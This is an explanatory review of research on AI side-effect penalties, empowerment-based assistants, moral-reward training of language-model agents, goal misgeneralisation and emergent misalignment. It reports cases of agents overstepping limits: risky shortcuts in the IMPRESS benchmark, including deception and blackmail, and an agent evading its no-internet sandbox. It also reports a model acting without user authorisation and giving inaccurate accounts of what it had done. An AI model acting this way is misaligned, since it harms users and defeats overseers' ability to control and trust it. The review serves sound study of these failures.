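The 2020 paper measures side effects by their cost to later tasks. At intervals, the agent imagines a randomly chosen future task and receives extra reward for being able to complete it. To prevent interference, it compares itself with an imaginary agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent needs *n* steps to finish the future task and the imaginary one needs *n*′, the reward in a predictable environment is proportional to

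γ^max(*n*, *n*′)

If the real agent needs 3 steps and the imaginary one needs 5, the reward is proportional to γ⁵, so the real agent gets nothing extra for being faster. It gets 0 for a task that the imaginary agent could never finish, so it has no reason to save the sushi for later. This comparison provably removes the incentive to interfere when every action has only one possible outcome.

The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In the coin tests, boxes stood between the agent and two or three coins.

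| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Keeping the starting state reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agents in the last two rows estimated the future-task reward with a neural network. Agents that calculated it exactly and used the baseline committed no unwanted acts in the first four tests, but the calculation ran out of memory on the fifth. The baseline made no difference to side effects in these tests, but it almost eliminated the interference.

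### Helping without knowing the goal

An agent can also increase people's options. In early experiments, one assistant usually helped one person. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) placed a simulated person in a grid behind blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. One version of the assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements, and another increased the person's empowerment. Each table cell gives the success rate over 100 trials, followed by the average number of steps in the successful trials.

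| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all spaces | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Increases a cheaper estimate of empowerment | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

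When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem because it didn't guess the goal, but people took longer to reach it. Du and colleagues also tested the estimate that needs less computation with real users steering a simulated lunar lander. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and the users landed successfully more often.

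*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, 2021) describes agents that learn to increase the number of states another agent can reach, for instance by opening a door. They performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a method for larger problems. A neural network learns to predict future states with and without knowledge of a person's latest action. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the action improves the prediction, because the action then affects what happens next.

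An assistant like these responds directly to lost options, including those in a blocked doorway, but only the options of the person it serves.

### What happens to bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to this kind of experiment. The bystander and the user each walked towards their own goals on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes, while the assistant learned to help only the user. The researchers then compared the bystander's total discounted empowerment *J* under two assistants:

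disempowerment = *J*(with a random assistant) − *J*(with the trained assistant)

A positive result means the trained assistant was worse for the bystander than one acting at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
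| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant received no reward for hurting the bystander. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when the user was near. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimates assumed that the bystander moved at random.

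A proof in the paper shows when such losses add up. Ignoring discounting, suppose the trained assistant makes 5 more moves that help the user but harm the bystander than the random assistant does, and the bystander loses at least 0.4 bits each time. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits from these extra moves, and ends up worse off unless the assistant's other effects give back as much.

The percentages depend partly on the baseline, which determines whether failing to help counts as harm. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved it because the user had no use for that corner. This counted as disempowerment because the baseline was a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box alone would not have counted as disempowerment.

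Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers also acknowledge that there is no obvious way to choose how much weight to give each person.

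Adding up bits can also allow drastic losses. If the user's options grow from 8 cells to 16 while the bystander's shrink from 2 to 1, the total stays at 4 bits, although the bystander can no longer go anywhere. This trade would score worse under a measure that gives extra weight to people with few options. For example, suppose the assistant receives a penalty of 1/*n* for each person, where *n* is the number of cells that person can reach. The total penalty rises from 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 to 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625.

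Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that is averse to inequality and risk. Their measure of power covers a wide variety of possible goals and allows for people's limited rationality and social norms. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) first combines a person's ability to reach each of many goals into a measure of that person's power, then combines power across people, future times, and the ways events might unfold.

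After working through typical situations, Heitzig and Potham cautiously conclude that such an objective might be safer than having an agent maximize utility directly. Their agents maximize this objective only softly, meaning that they favour better actions but don't always choose the best one. Someone still has to make a moral judgement about how strongly the formula should favour people with little power.

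### Options and welfare

More options don't always make people better off. If a robot in a care home unlocks the medicine store, it gives a confused resident more places to go but also puts the resident in danger. A longer time horizon doesn't solve this, even though a poisoned person eventually has no options left, because the formula counts what people could do, and the resident could leave the medicine alone. To recognise the danger, the robot must predict what the resident is likely to do. Allowing for limited rationality, as Heitzig and Potham propose, could help if the robot's model of the resident is good enough.

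Salge and Polani acknowledge that a robot would need a far longer horizon than usual to recognise the benefit of environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later. They consider human empowerment best suited to preventing immediate obstruction and interference.

Counting options also doesn't account for which options people care about. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent's empowerment could stay the same even if it destroyed a vase by putting it on the belt in place of the sushi. Relative reachability would count the lost states, but it gives every state the same weight. Learning the weights from human feedback, as they suggest, would make the measure more useful, but the signal would then depend on a learned model of what people value, and such models have weaknesses on unfamiliar inputs.

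Some norms forbid acts that leave everyone's options intact. For example, a hospital robot could read a patient's letter and put it back, lie about something trivial, or insult a visitor. A defender of the general drive can reply that the model describes people's situations too narrowly. If it included who knows what, reading the letter would remove the patient's option of keeping its contents secret. This works for privacy, but a designer must first realise that knowledge matters and add it to the model. It is much harder to explain what is wrong with an insult as a loss of options.

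Other norms require an agent to reduce somebody's options, for example by keeping the medicine store locked. A drive to preserve options therefore can't replace the list of norms, but it could cover harms that nobody thought to list. As a compromise, Turner and colleagues suggest taking the auxiliary goals from tasks the agent has already learned, such as cleaning or handling vases. The penalty would then apply to anything that affected those tasks, without a separate rule for each kind of mess or breakage.

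### The cost of looking ahead

Exact calculations are feasible only in small worlds. With 5 possible actions, there are 125 sequences of 3 steps and nearly 10 million of 10 steps. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so 1,000 states give a million pairs. Sampling and neural networks make the computation manageable but lose some accuracy. Du and colleagues' approximation, for example, occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. In their 2025 experiments, Yang and colleagues still looked only three steps ahead.

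A change of environment makes this harder, because the formula stays the same but the robot's model may not fit the new place. A model built around office workers would count a staircase as an option for a patient in a wheelchair. Salge and Polani note that uncertainty lowers estimated empowerment, whether the world is unpredictable or the robot has not yet learned how it works. In an unfamiliar ward, the robot might therefore underestimate how many options a patient has and do too little to protect them.

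## Do language-model agents trained on moral rewards keep to them in new situations?

Unlike an agent that starts from nothing in a grid, a language-model agent has already learned from text roughly what promises, queues and doorways are, so a norm it learns in one setting might carry over to others that people describe in similar terms. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested this by training a language model with moral rewards on the Prisoner's Dilemma and then having it play other games.

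The agents received the moral reward only during training, and their policies were frozen during the tests. The experiments therefore measure how well the trained behavior carries over to new situations. They don't test what would happen if the agents kept learning from the reward.

### Training on the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They chose a small model because many agents are likely to run on cheap devices. Before each move, the model received a prompt with the payoff table and both players' previous moves, and had to answer "action1" to cooperate or "action2" to defect. The researchers left out the game's name so that the model could not simply repeat text about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training data. The prompt also included a question about which action would achieve the highest possible score,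 so the moral agents had to learn to act against the wording of their instructions.

Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got 0. Defecting earned the agent 1 point more than cooperating whatever the opponent did, as in the researchers' earlier version of the game.

Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each with five rounds and one policy update. The opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous move. (In other runs, two language models trained against each other, with broadly similar results.) The agent lost 6 points if it answered with anything but the two permitted words. The researchers averaged their results over five random seeds. They reused the moral reward formulas from their experiments with simpler agents, with the deontological penalty now set to 3.

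| Reward during training | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Defect nearly every time |
| Deontological penalty | Almost never defect against a player who had just cooperated, and cooperate in general |
| Sum of both players' payoffs (utilitarian) | Cooperate |
| Its own payoff and the deontological penalty | Cooperate and defect about equally often, but avoid defecting against a cooperator |

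The last row fits the penalty threshold, since a penalty of 3 outweighs a gain of 1. The deontological agent also learned to prefer cooperation against a defector, even though defecting there carried no penalty.

The selfish agent's behaviour is evidence that the moral agents were not cooperating merely to avoid retaliation. A far-sighted selfish agent would have cooperated with an opponent that copies its moves, but this one defected, which suggests that it learned in training to judge each round separately. This inference assumes that the moral agents were equally short-sighted.

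### Four unfamiliar games

The researchers then tested each agent on the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other two-player games, with "action3" and "action4" as the new words for cooperating and defecting. The opponent now moved at random. To compare agents across games, they measured moral regret:

moral regret = highest moral reward attainable − moral reward received

An agent with a regret of 0 earned the highest moral reward it could. Under the deontological reward, the highest possible total is 0, so an agent that twice defects against a cooperator has a regret of 6. Under the utilitarian reward, the highest possible total depends on the game, so the researchers rescaled the results to make them comparable.

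The table gives the sum of both players' payoffs for each outcome. The last two columns, calculated from those sums, give the average per round for an agent that always makes the same choice against an opponent equally likely to make either choice.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
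| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The deontological agent almost always followed its norm in all five games. It also mostly defected after its opponent defected, so it had learned to respond to the previous move rather than simply cooperate with everyone.

The utilitarian agent cooperated practically every time, whatever the payoffs. This was the wrong choice by its own standard in Defective Coordination, the only one of the five games in which the players are best off if both defect. That game was therefore the clearest test of whether the agent had learned to promote collective welfare or just to cooperate, and the agent failed it. Its regret was higher in all three coordination games (Stag Hunt, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination) than in the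 Prisoner's Dilemma, and was highest in Defective Coordination.

Tennant and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian agent learned a bias towards cooperation because mutual cooperation was the best outcome in the only game it trained on. They also consider that it might have been unable to take its opponent's previous move into account. The first explanation is more convincing, because the same model did respond to previous moves when trained on the deontological penalty, and a random opponent's last move doesn't help predict its next one. The utilitarian agent needed to use the payoff table, which its training had never required.

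The deontological agent had an easier test, because its norm depends only on the name of the action and the opponent's last move. An agent can follow such a norm in any game without reading the payoffs, so it may also follow the norm where it no longer serves its purpose. In Defective Coordination, for example, "defecting" can earn both players 4 points, so there is little reason to call it a betrayal.

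A low regret score also doesn't show which value an agent has learned. The utilitarian agent did about as well as the deontological one on the deontological measure, because an agent that never defects won't defect against a cooperator.

### Learned values or learned words?

Several further tests by Tennant and colleagues cast doubt on how much the agents had understood. One test restored the original two words but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperating. The selfish agent then appeared very moral, and the moral agents appeared worse. The agents were still choosing the words that had earned reward in training, even though the payoff table they were given showed that the consequences had changed.

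The successful tests with new words do not necessarily contradict this. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may have matched the words by their order, since "action3" comes before "action4" just as "action1" comes before "action2". They also tried four layouts of the payoff table, and most agents behaved similarly in all but the one that reversed both the rows and the columns. That layout put cooperation in the bottom-left corner, where defection had been. The selfish agents then cooperated as often as they had previously defected, because they had learned to favour a position in the table at least as much as a strategy.

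The agents did well when sentences replaced the table but still gave the numbers, and worse when the numbers were left out. In one test without numbers, the agent shared a flat with a friend and had to choose between cleaning it and waiting for the friend to do so. The agents' choices were closer to random, although the moral agents still leaned towards cleaning and the selfish ones towards waiting. Of all the tests, this one most resembles an everyday norm, and the moral training had less effect in it. The parcel robot that doesn't treat a gap in a curtain as a doorway has a similar problem.

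Selfishness carried over too. When the text mentioned a game and the opponent's last move but gave no payoffs, the selfish agents still chose the word for defecting more often than chance after the opponent had cooperated. Evidently, both wanted and unwanted habits can spread to loosely related situations.

It is also unclear whether the training worked better than simply telling the model what to value. The researchers instructed a model without this training to act as a deontologist or a utilitarian, but it failed to answer with the permitted words, so they could not compare the two approaches.

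### Unlearning a selfish strategy

In another experiment, the agent trained on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on one of the two moral rewards for another 500. Tennant and colleagues call the resulting change in the agent's priorities "unlearning", but they do not claim that it loses any knowledge. Both moral rewards made the agent more cooperative, but not as cooperative as agents trained on a moral reward from the start. This may be because it had only 500 moral episodes, while those agents had 1,000.

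In the later tests on the five games, the converted agents played much like the purely moral ones. But when a test gave the opponent's last move without any payoffs, agents that had switched from selfish to deontological training tended to answer defection with defection, as the selfish agents did, while the purely deontological agents tended to answer cooperation with cooperation. The switched agents may therefore have kept some of their old strategy in situations the new training did not cover.

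The result is encouraging for developers who want to correct an existing agent, but less so for those who want a norm to last, because later training on task reward might replace a moral habit just as easily. Tennant and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### From games to written dilemmas

An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that the games in this earlier work were too similar to the training game to prove that the agent had learned a general principle. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on moral dilemmas written in ordinary prose. Their dataset contains 680 scenarios in which human annotators disagreed about which of two actions was better.

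An and Du used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to label what each moral framework recommends in every scenario. The model reasoned through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a follower of virtue ethics, which asks what an action reveals about a person's character. In one scenario, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

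Most of the 680 scenarios played no part in the reinforcement learning. An and Du kept the 171 on which the frameworks disagreed, trained on 119 of them, and tested on another 50. They trained a separate agent for each framework. The agent wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and its reward had two parts:

- It received 3 points for choosing the action that matched the framework's label, lost 1 point for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear.
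- It received 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the framework that appeared in its reasoning, up to a maximum of 2 points.

The right choice is worth 4 points more than the wrong one, so an agent cannot make up for a wrong choice by using the right vocabulary. But it earns the vocabulary points whether or not its reasoning influences its choice. Fluent utilitarian language is therefore weak evidence that the agent has adopted utilitarianism.

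The test prompts did not mention any framework. The scores below, which run from 0 to 1, come from the 50 unseen scenarios.

| Framework | Before reinforcement learning | Best score during training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 | 0.757 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 | 0.450 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 | None |

These are large gains, but a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the agent made the utilitarian choice 96.4 per cent of the time. An and Du first calculated *s*, the share of a framework's recommended actions that the agent chose, for each of the three frameworks. They then converted the shares into scores that add up to 1:

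score for framework *f* = e^(*s*_f/τ) / (sum of e^(*s*/τ) over all three frameworks)

τ controls how much the formula magnifies differences. If an agent matches the utilitarian label in 70 per cent of scenarios and each of the others in 40 per cent, its utilitarian score is about 0.40 when τ is 1 and about 0.91 when τ is 0.1. With τ at 1, even an agent that always matched one framework and never matched the others would score only 0.58. The reported 0.964 must therefore come from a much smaller τ, and the agent's decisions changed less than the gain of 0.757 suggests.

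An and Du also reported each agent's best score on the test scenarios at any point in training, which can overstate performance because some high scores occur by chance. The deontological agent peaked at step 75 of 150 and then got worse. The virtue agent only got worse. An and Du think that the original model's preference for virtue ethics made further training ineffective.

The new scenarios came from the same dataset as the training scenarios and also offered a choice between two actions. In both sets, the correct answers were Claude Sonnet 4's interpretation of each moral framework. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can learn to predict that model's moral labels in dilemmas it hasn't seen. It doesn't show whether the agent would follow the same principles when nobody had laid out a dilemma for it.

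Deliberate pressure can also weaken moral training. Arth Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that hostile role instructions lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's ethical conduct score by an average of 0.162 on a scale of 0 to 1. Moral rewards cut this decline to about 0.03, but the model's accuracy on an ethics test fell from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent.

### Ordinary jobs with a risky shortcut

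Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested what agents do when nobody is attacking them or has pointed out a moral choice. Their benchmark, IMPRESS, measures "intrinsic value misalignment", meaning harmful conduct that comes from the agent's own decisions and not from a malicious request or a broken tool. This use of "intrinsic" is unrelated to intrinsic value signals. Developers did not use the methods of Tennant and colleagues or An and Du to train the 21 agents in the study or the newer OpenAI models discussed below. The behaviour of these systems is therefore evidence of what developers' usual training achieves, which is the baseline that explicit moral rewards would have to improve on.

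Each scenario gives the agent a role, a background, a log of recent events and a set of working software tools. In one, the agent summarises patient records for a hospital overwhelmed by an emergency. A nurse is waiting for the next summary, and another ambulance is on its way. The agent can keep using its summarising tool, or it can work faster by sending the records to an outside service, which would breach the patients' privacy. Every scenario has at least one acceptable solution, so the agent is never forced to do harm.

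The agents took the risky action in 20.9 per cent of scenarios on average, ranging from 10.7 per cent for Claude 4.5 to 25.6 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B. The researchers designed the scenarios to create temptation, so these figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in daily use. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the results, and in a sample of 60 runs human reviewers agreed with it 95 per cent of the time about whether the agent had taken a risky action.

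How often agents broke a norm varied greatly with the type of norm. They disclosed sensitive data in 41.5 per cent of the scenarios designed to tempt them to, and practised deception in 37.0 per cent, but resorted to blackmail in only 0.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training covers blackmail unambiguously, whereas it is less obvious when sharing data becomes a violation. They read 20 of the failures themselves and found that in 16 the agent had recognised the competing values and put efficiency or convenience ahead of safety.

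A model can also appear well behaved because it is incompetent. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, had a fairly low rate of risky actions (16.6 per cent), but it often failed to do anything useful. Among the runs that solved the problem, small models had a higher share of risky actions than large ones.

The most important comparison for moral training involved a single model, GPT-4.1, in three tests based on the same kind of scenario.

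| What GPT-4.1 had to do | How often it approved or took the risky action |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the risky action was ethical | 3.25% |
| Choose between a safe action and the risky one | 13.5% |
| Carry out the job with tools | 20% |

GPT-4.1 usually identified the risky action as wrong when asked, but took it far more often when it had a task to complete. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the first two tests used short summaries and the third used the full scenario. The result is still a reason for caution about MoralReason, because its agents only had to choose between two options in a written dilemma, and an agent could score well on that test yet behave worse when carrying out a task.

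Simple safeguards did little to close the gap. An instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour lowered GPT-4.1's rate of risky actions from 20 to 17 per cent. It prevented some violations but led to new ones in scenarios the model had previously handled safely. A separate safety filter that reviewed the finished runs flagged only 1.5 per cent of them, and most of the flagged runs contained no risky action.

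### Staying within authorised scope

The agents in IMPRESS are no longer the most capable ones. The evidence on newer models mostly concerns one norm, that an agent should do only what its user has authorised. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

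A Reuters report carried by CNA the same day, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, describes two problems found in OpenAI's tests. The model had trouble with what the company calls "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also deceptive more often than the previous model, including by giving inaccurate accounts of what it had or hadn't done.

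GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Developers want an agent to keep going when a task becomes difficult, and the new model did this better, but sometimes the obstacle is a limit the agent should respect.

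This may be another case of the threshold problem, if training that rewarded the model for finishing difficult jobs also raised the reward for finishing them without permission. OpenAI had not identified the cause and said it would investigate. The case still shows that a new version of an agent can follow a norm less reliably than the previous one, even when the developer wants to preserve that behavior and tests for it.

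Outside tests found similar problems in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in simulations the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, the components that other programs depend on. The institute stressed that its tests did not affect any real systems.

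Agents have also overstepped their limits outside simulations. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent, which was meant to train without internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

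In that incident, OpenAI learned of the violation from a monitor that did not depend on the agent's honesty. An ordinary user often has only the agent's own account of its work. The two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra are therefore worse together than either would be alone, because if an agent exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did, the user may never know that anything needs correcting.

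## Why can a norm fail after a shift even when the signal was right?

An agent can judge conduct correctly and still behave badly. GPT-4.1 rejected the risky action almost every time when asked about it, yet took it in a fifth of its jobs. Similarly, a value signal may still score conduct as the norm requires in a new environment while the policy it trains no longer complies. The reverse can also happen, because the new environment may affect only one of them.

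Suppose the parcel robot moves to the hospital, where people walk through gaps in curtains the way the office staff walked through doorways. Waiting in an alcove is worth 5.31, while waiting in a gap is worth 6.56 without the penalty and 4.56 with it.

| | Robot keeps out of the gaps | Robot blocks the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Signal penalises blocking a gap | Further training preserves the good conduct | Further training repairs the policy |
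| Signal overlooks blocking a gap | Further training erodes the good conduct | Further training entrenches the bad conduct |

If the signal penalises blocking and the robot still blocks, the problem is in the policy. The robot initially estimates the value of waiting in a gap at about 6.56, but each wait incurs a 2-point penalty, so the estimate falls towards 4.56 and the robot moves to the alcove.

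If the signal misses gaps, the robot may still keep out of them for a while, perhaps because it got used to waiting beside solid walls. Further training gradually removes this habit, as it did in the office once the staff stopped penalising the robot. Freezing the policy on arrival would have preserved the norm. Continued training can therefore restore a norm when the policy is at fault, but it can also remove one when the signal is at fault.

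When both are wrong, training makes the robot reach the gaps faster. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if an agent plans with a biased learned reward model, a more accurate model of the world helps it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

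### Two goals with the same reward

In goal misgeneralisation, the signal is right but the policy competently pursues something else. This happens in three steps:

1. During training, two goals earn the same reward. The office has only one place to wait outside a doorway, so a robot that keeps out of people's way behaves exactly like one that always heads for an alcove.
2. The learner adopts one of the goals. The rewards can't decide between them, so the outcome depends on which goal the network learns more easily and on chance, including the random values it starts from.
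3. The shift separates the goals. If the next building has a lift at the back of its alcove, a robot that learned to head for alcoves drives there without difficulty and blocks the lift.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use "goal" for any task consistent with the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent represents that task internally. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of capability.

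In their simplest example, which needs no neural network, an assistant books flights for a user, Alice, by adding up weights for price, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant looks for weights that reproduce her past choices and happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights. The table gives the scores for one of Alice's past choices and two flights she might see later.

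| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: price 7, non-stop, night (Alice chose this) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later: price 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| Later: price 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's past choice first, because avoiding a stop mattered more than anything else. They disagree about the later pair, and the assistant books the expensive night flight. More examples of the same kind would not have corrected this mistake. Correcting it would have required an example in which Alice chose between two non-stop flights.

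### Coins, shields and bad guides

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration. It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

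The agent also had a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic valued the spot just in front of the wall most. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned about the coin. A correct value signal could fail in the same way, because in many agents it reaches the policy only through a learned estimate like the critic's.

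Shah and colleagues found cases where nobody had moved the target. In one grid world, the agents changed the environment themselves. They earned a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught them, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed the monsters, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes.

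In another case, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that chose wrong orders, the agent kept following and did worse than one acting at random. It received its negative rewards as observations, but its policy did not respond to them, so access to a correct signal is evidently not enough to make an agent correct itself.

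Language models misgeneralise too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown values that the model asked the user for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it still asked what 6 was.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels, and returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α in average return, which is 0.01 if α is 1 per cent. If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem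 shows that this failure is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

Researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of the training levels. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a game with keys and chests, but about 1 per cent when a dish usually marked the cheese. A designer therefore can't assume that a percentage that is safe in one environment will be safe in another. The problem is worse for norms, because situations in which a norm and a rule that resembles it require different behaviour may be among the rarest in training.

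### Erosion by later training

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the policy doesn't change. Later training can also change the policy in two ways that make a norm disappear.

Training on task reward alone pushes the agent away from a norm that reduces reward, as when the robot drifted back to the doorway. The agent may also forget a norm that doesn't reduce reward. Suppose the robot learned to slow down near sleeping patients and then trains for months in a warehouse with no patients. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so adjustments made for the warehouse can change what the robot does in a hospital ward. If the robot stored its estimates in a table instead, the warehouse training would leave the entries for wards unchanged.

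An intrinsic value signal counters the first kind of loss by keeping the penalty in the reward. It does much less to prevent forgetting, because it scores only conduct that occurs, and in the warehouse the robot never passes a patient. The trainer would have to mix some ward situations into the warehouse training so that the signal could score how the robot behaves around patients.

Language models also lose trained behavior in this way. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues on "alignment midtraining", which exposes a model to documents about good behavior before its final stages of training. The benefits often did not survive the later stages and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

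### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides weakening a norm, later training can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a language model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the training code was secure, or when the flawed code came with an educational purpose.

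Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, while others point to the intent the data imply or to the training process itself. The first two explanations resemble the robot's ambiguity about alcoves, because both "write flawed code" and "harm the user" fit the training examples, but "harm the user" applies to far more situations.

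Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of thirteen narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out test questions from the same subject as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room left for misconduct to increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise in deception from 50 to 70 per cent gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The average over all datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same questions barely changed, which suggests that the content of the answers caused the damage, and not just the loss of earlier good behaviour through extra training.

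The most extreme results call for some caution. Ministral lost 6.67 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect this loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided the effect because the training method adjusted only some parts of its unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

A single score can hide which norms have failed, and a developer who checks one norm after retraining learns little about the others. Gemma-4-31B had a low average of 0.079 but a change of 0.425 in deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on flawed code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies relied on, yet discrimination rose by 0.18.

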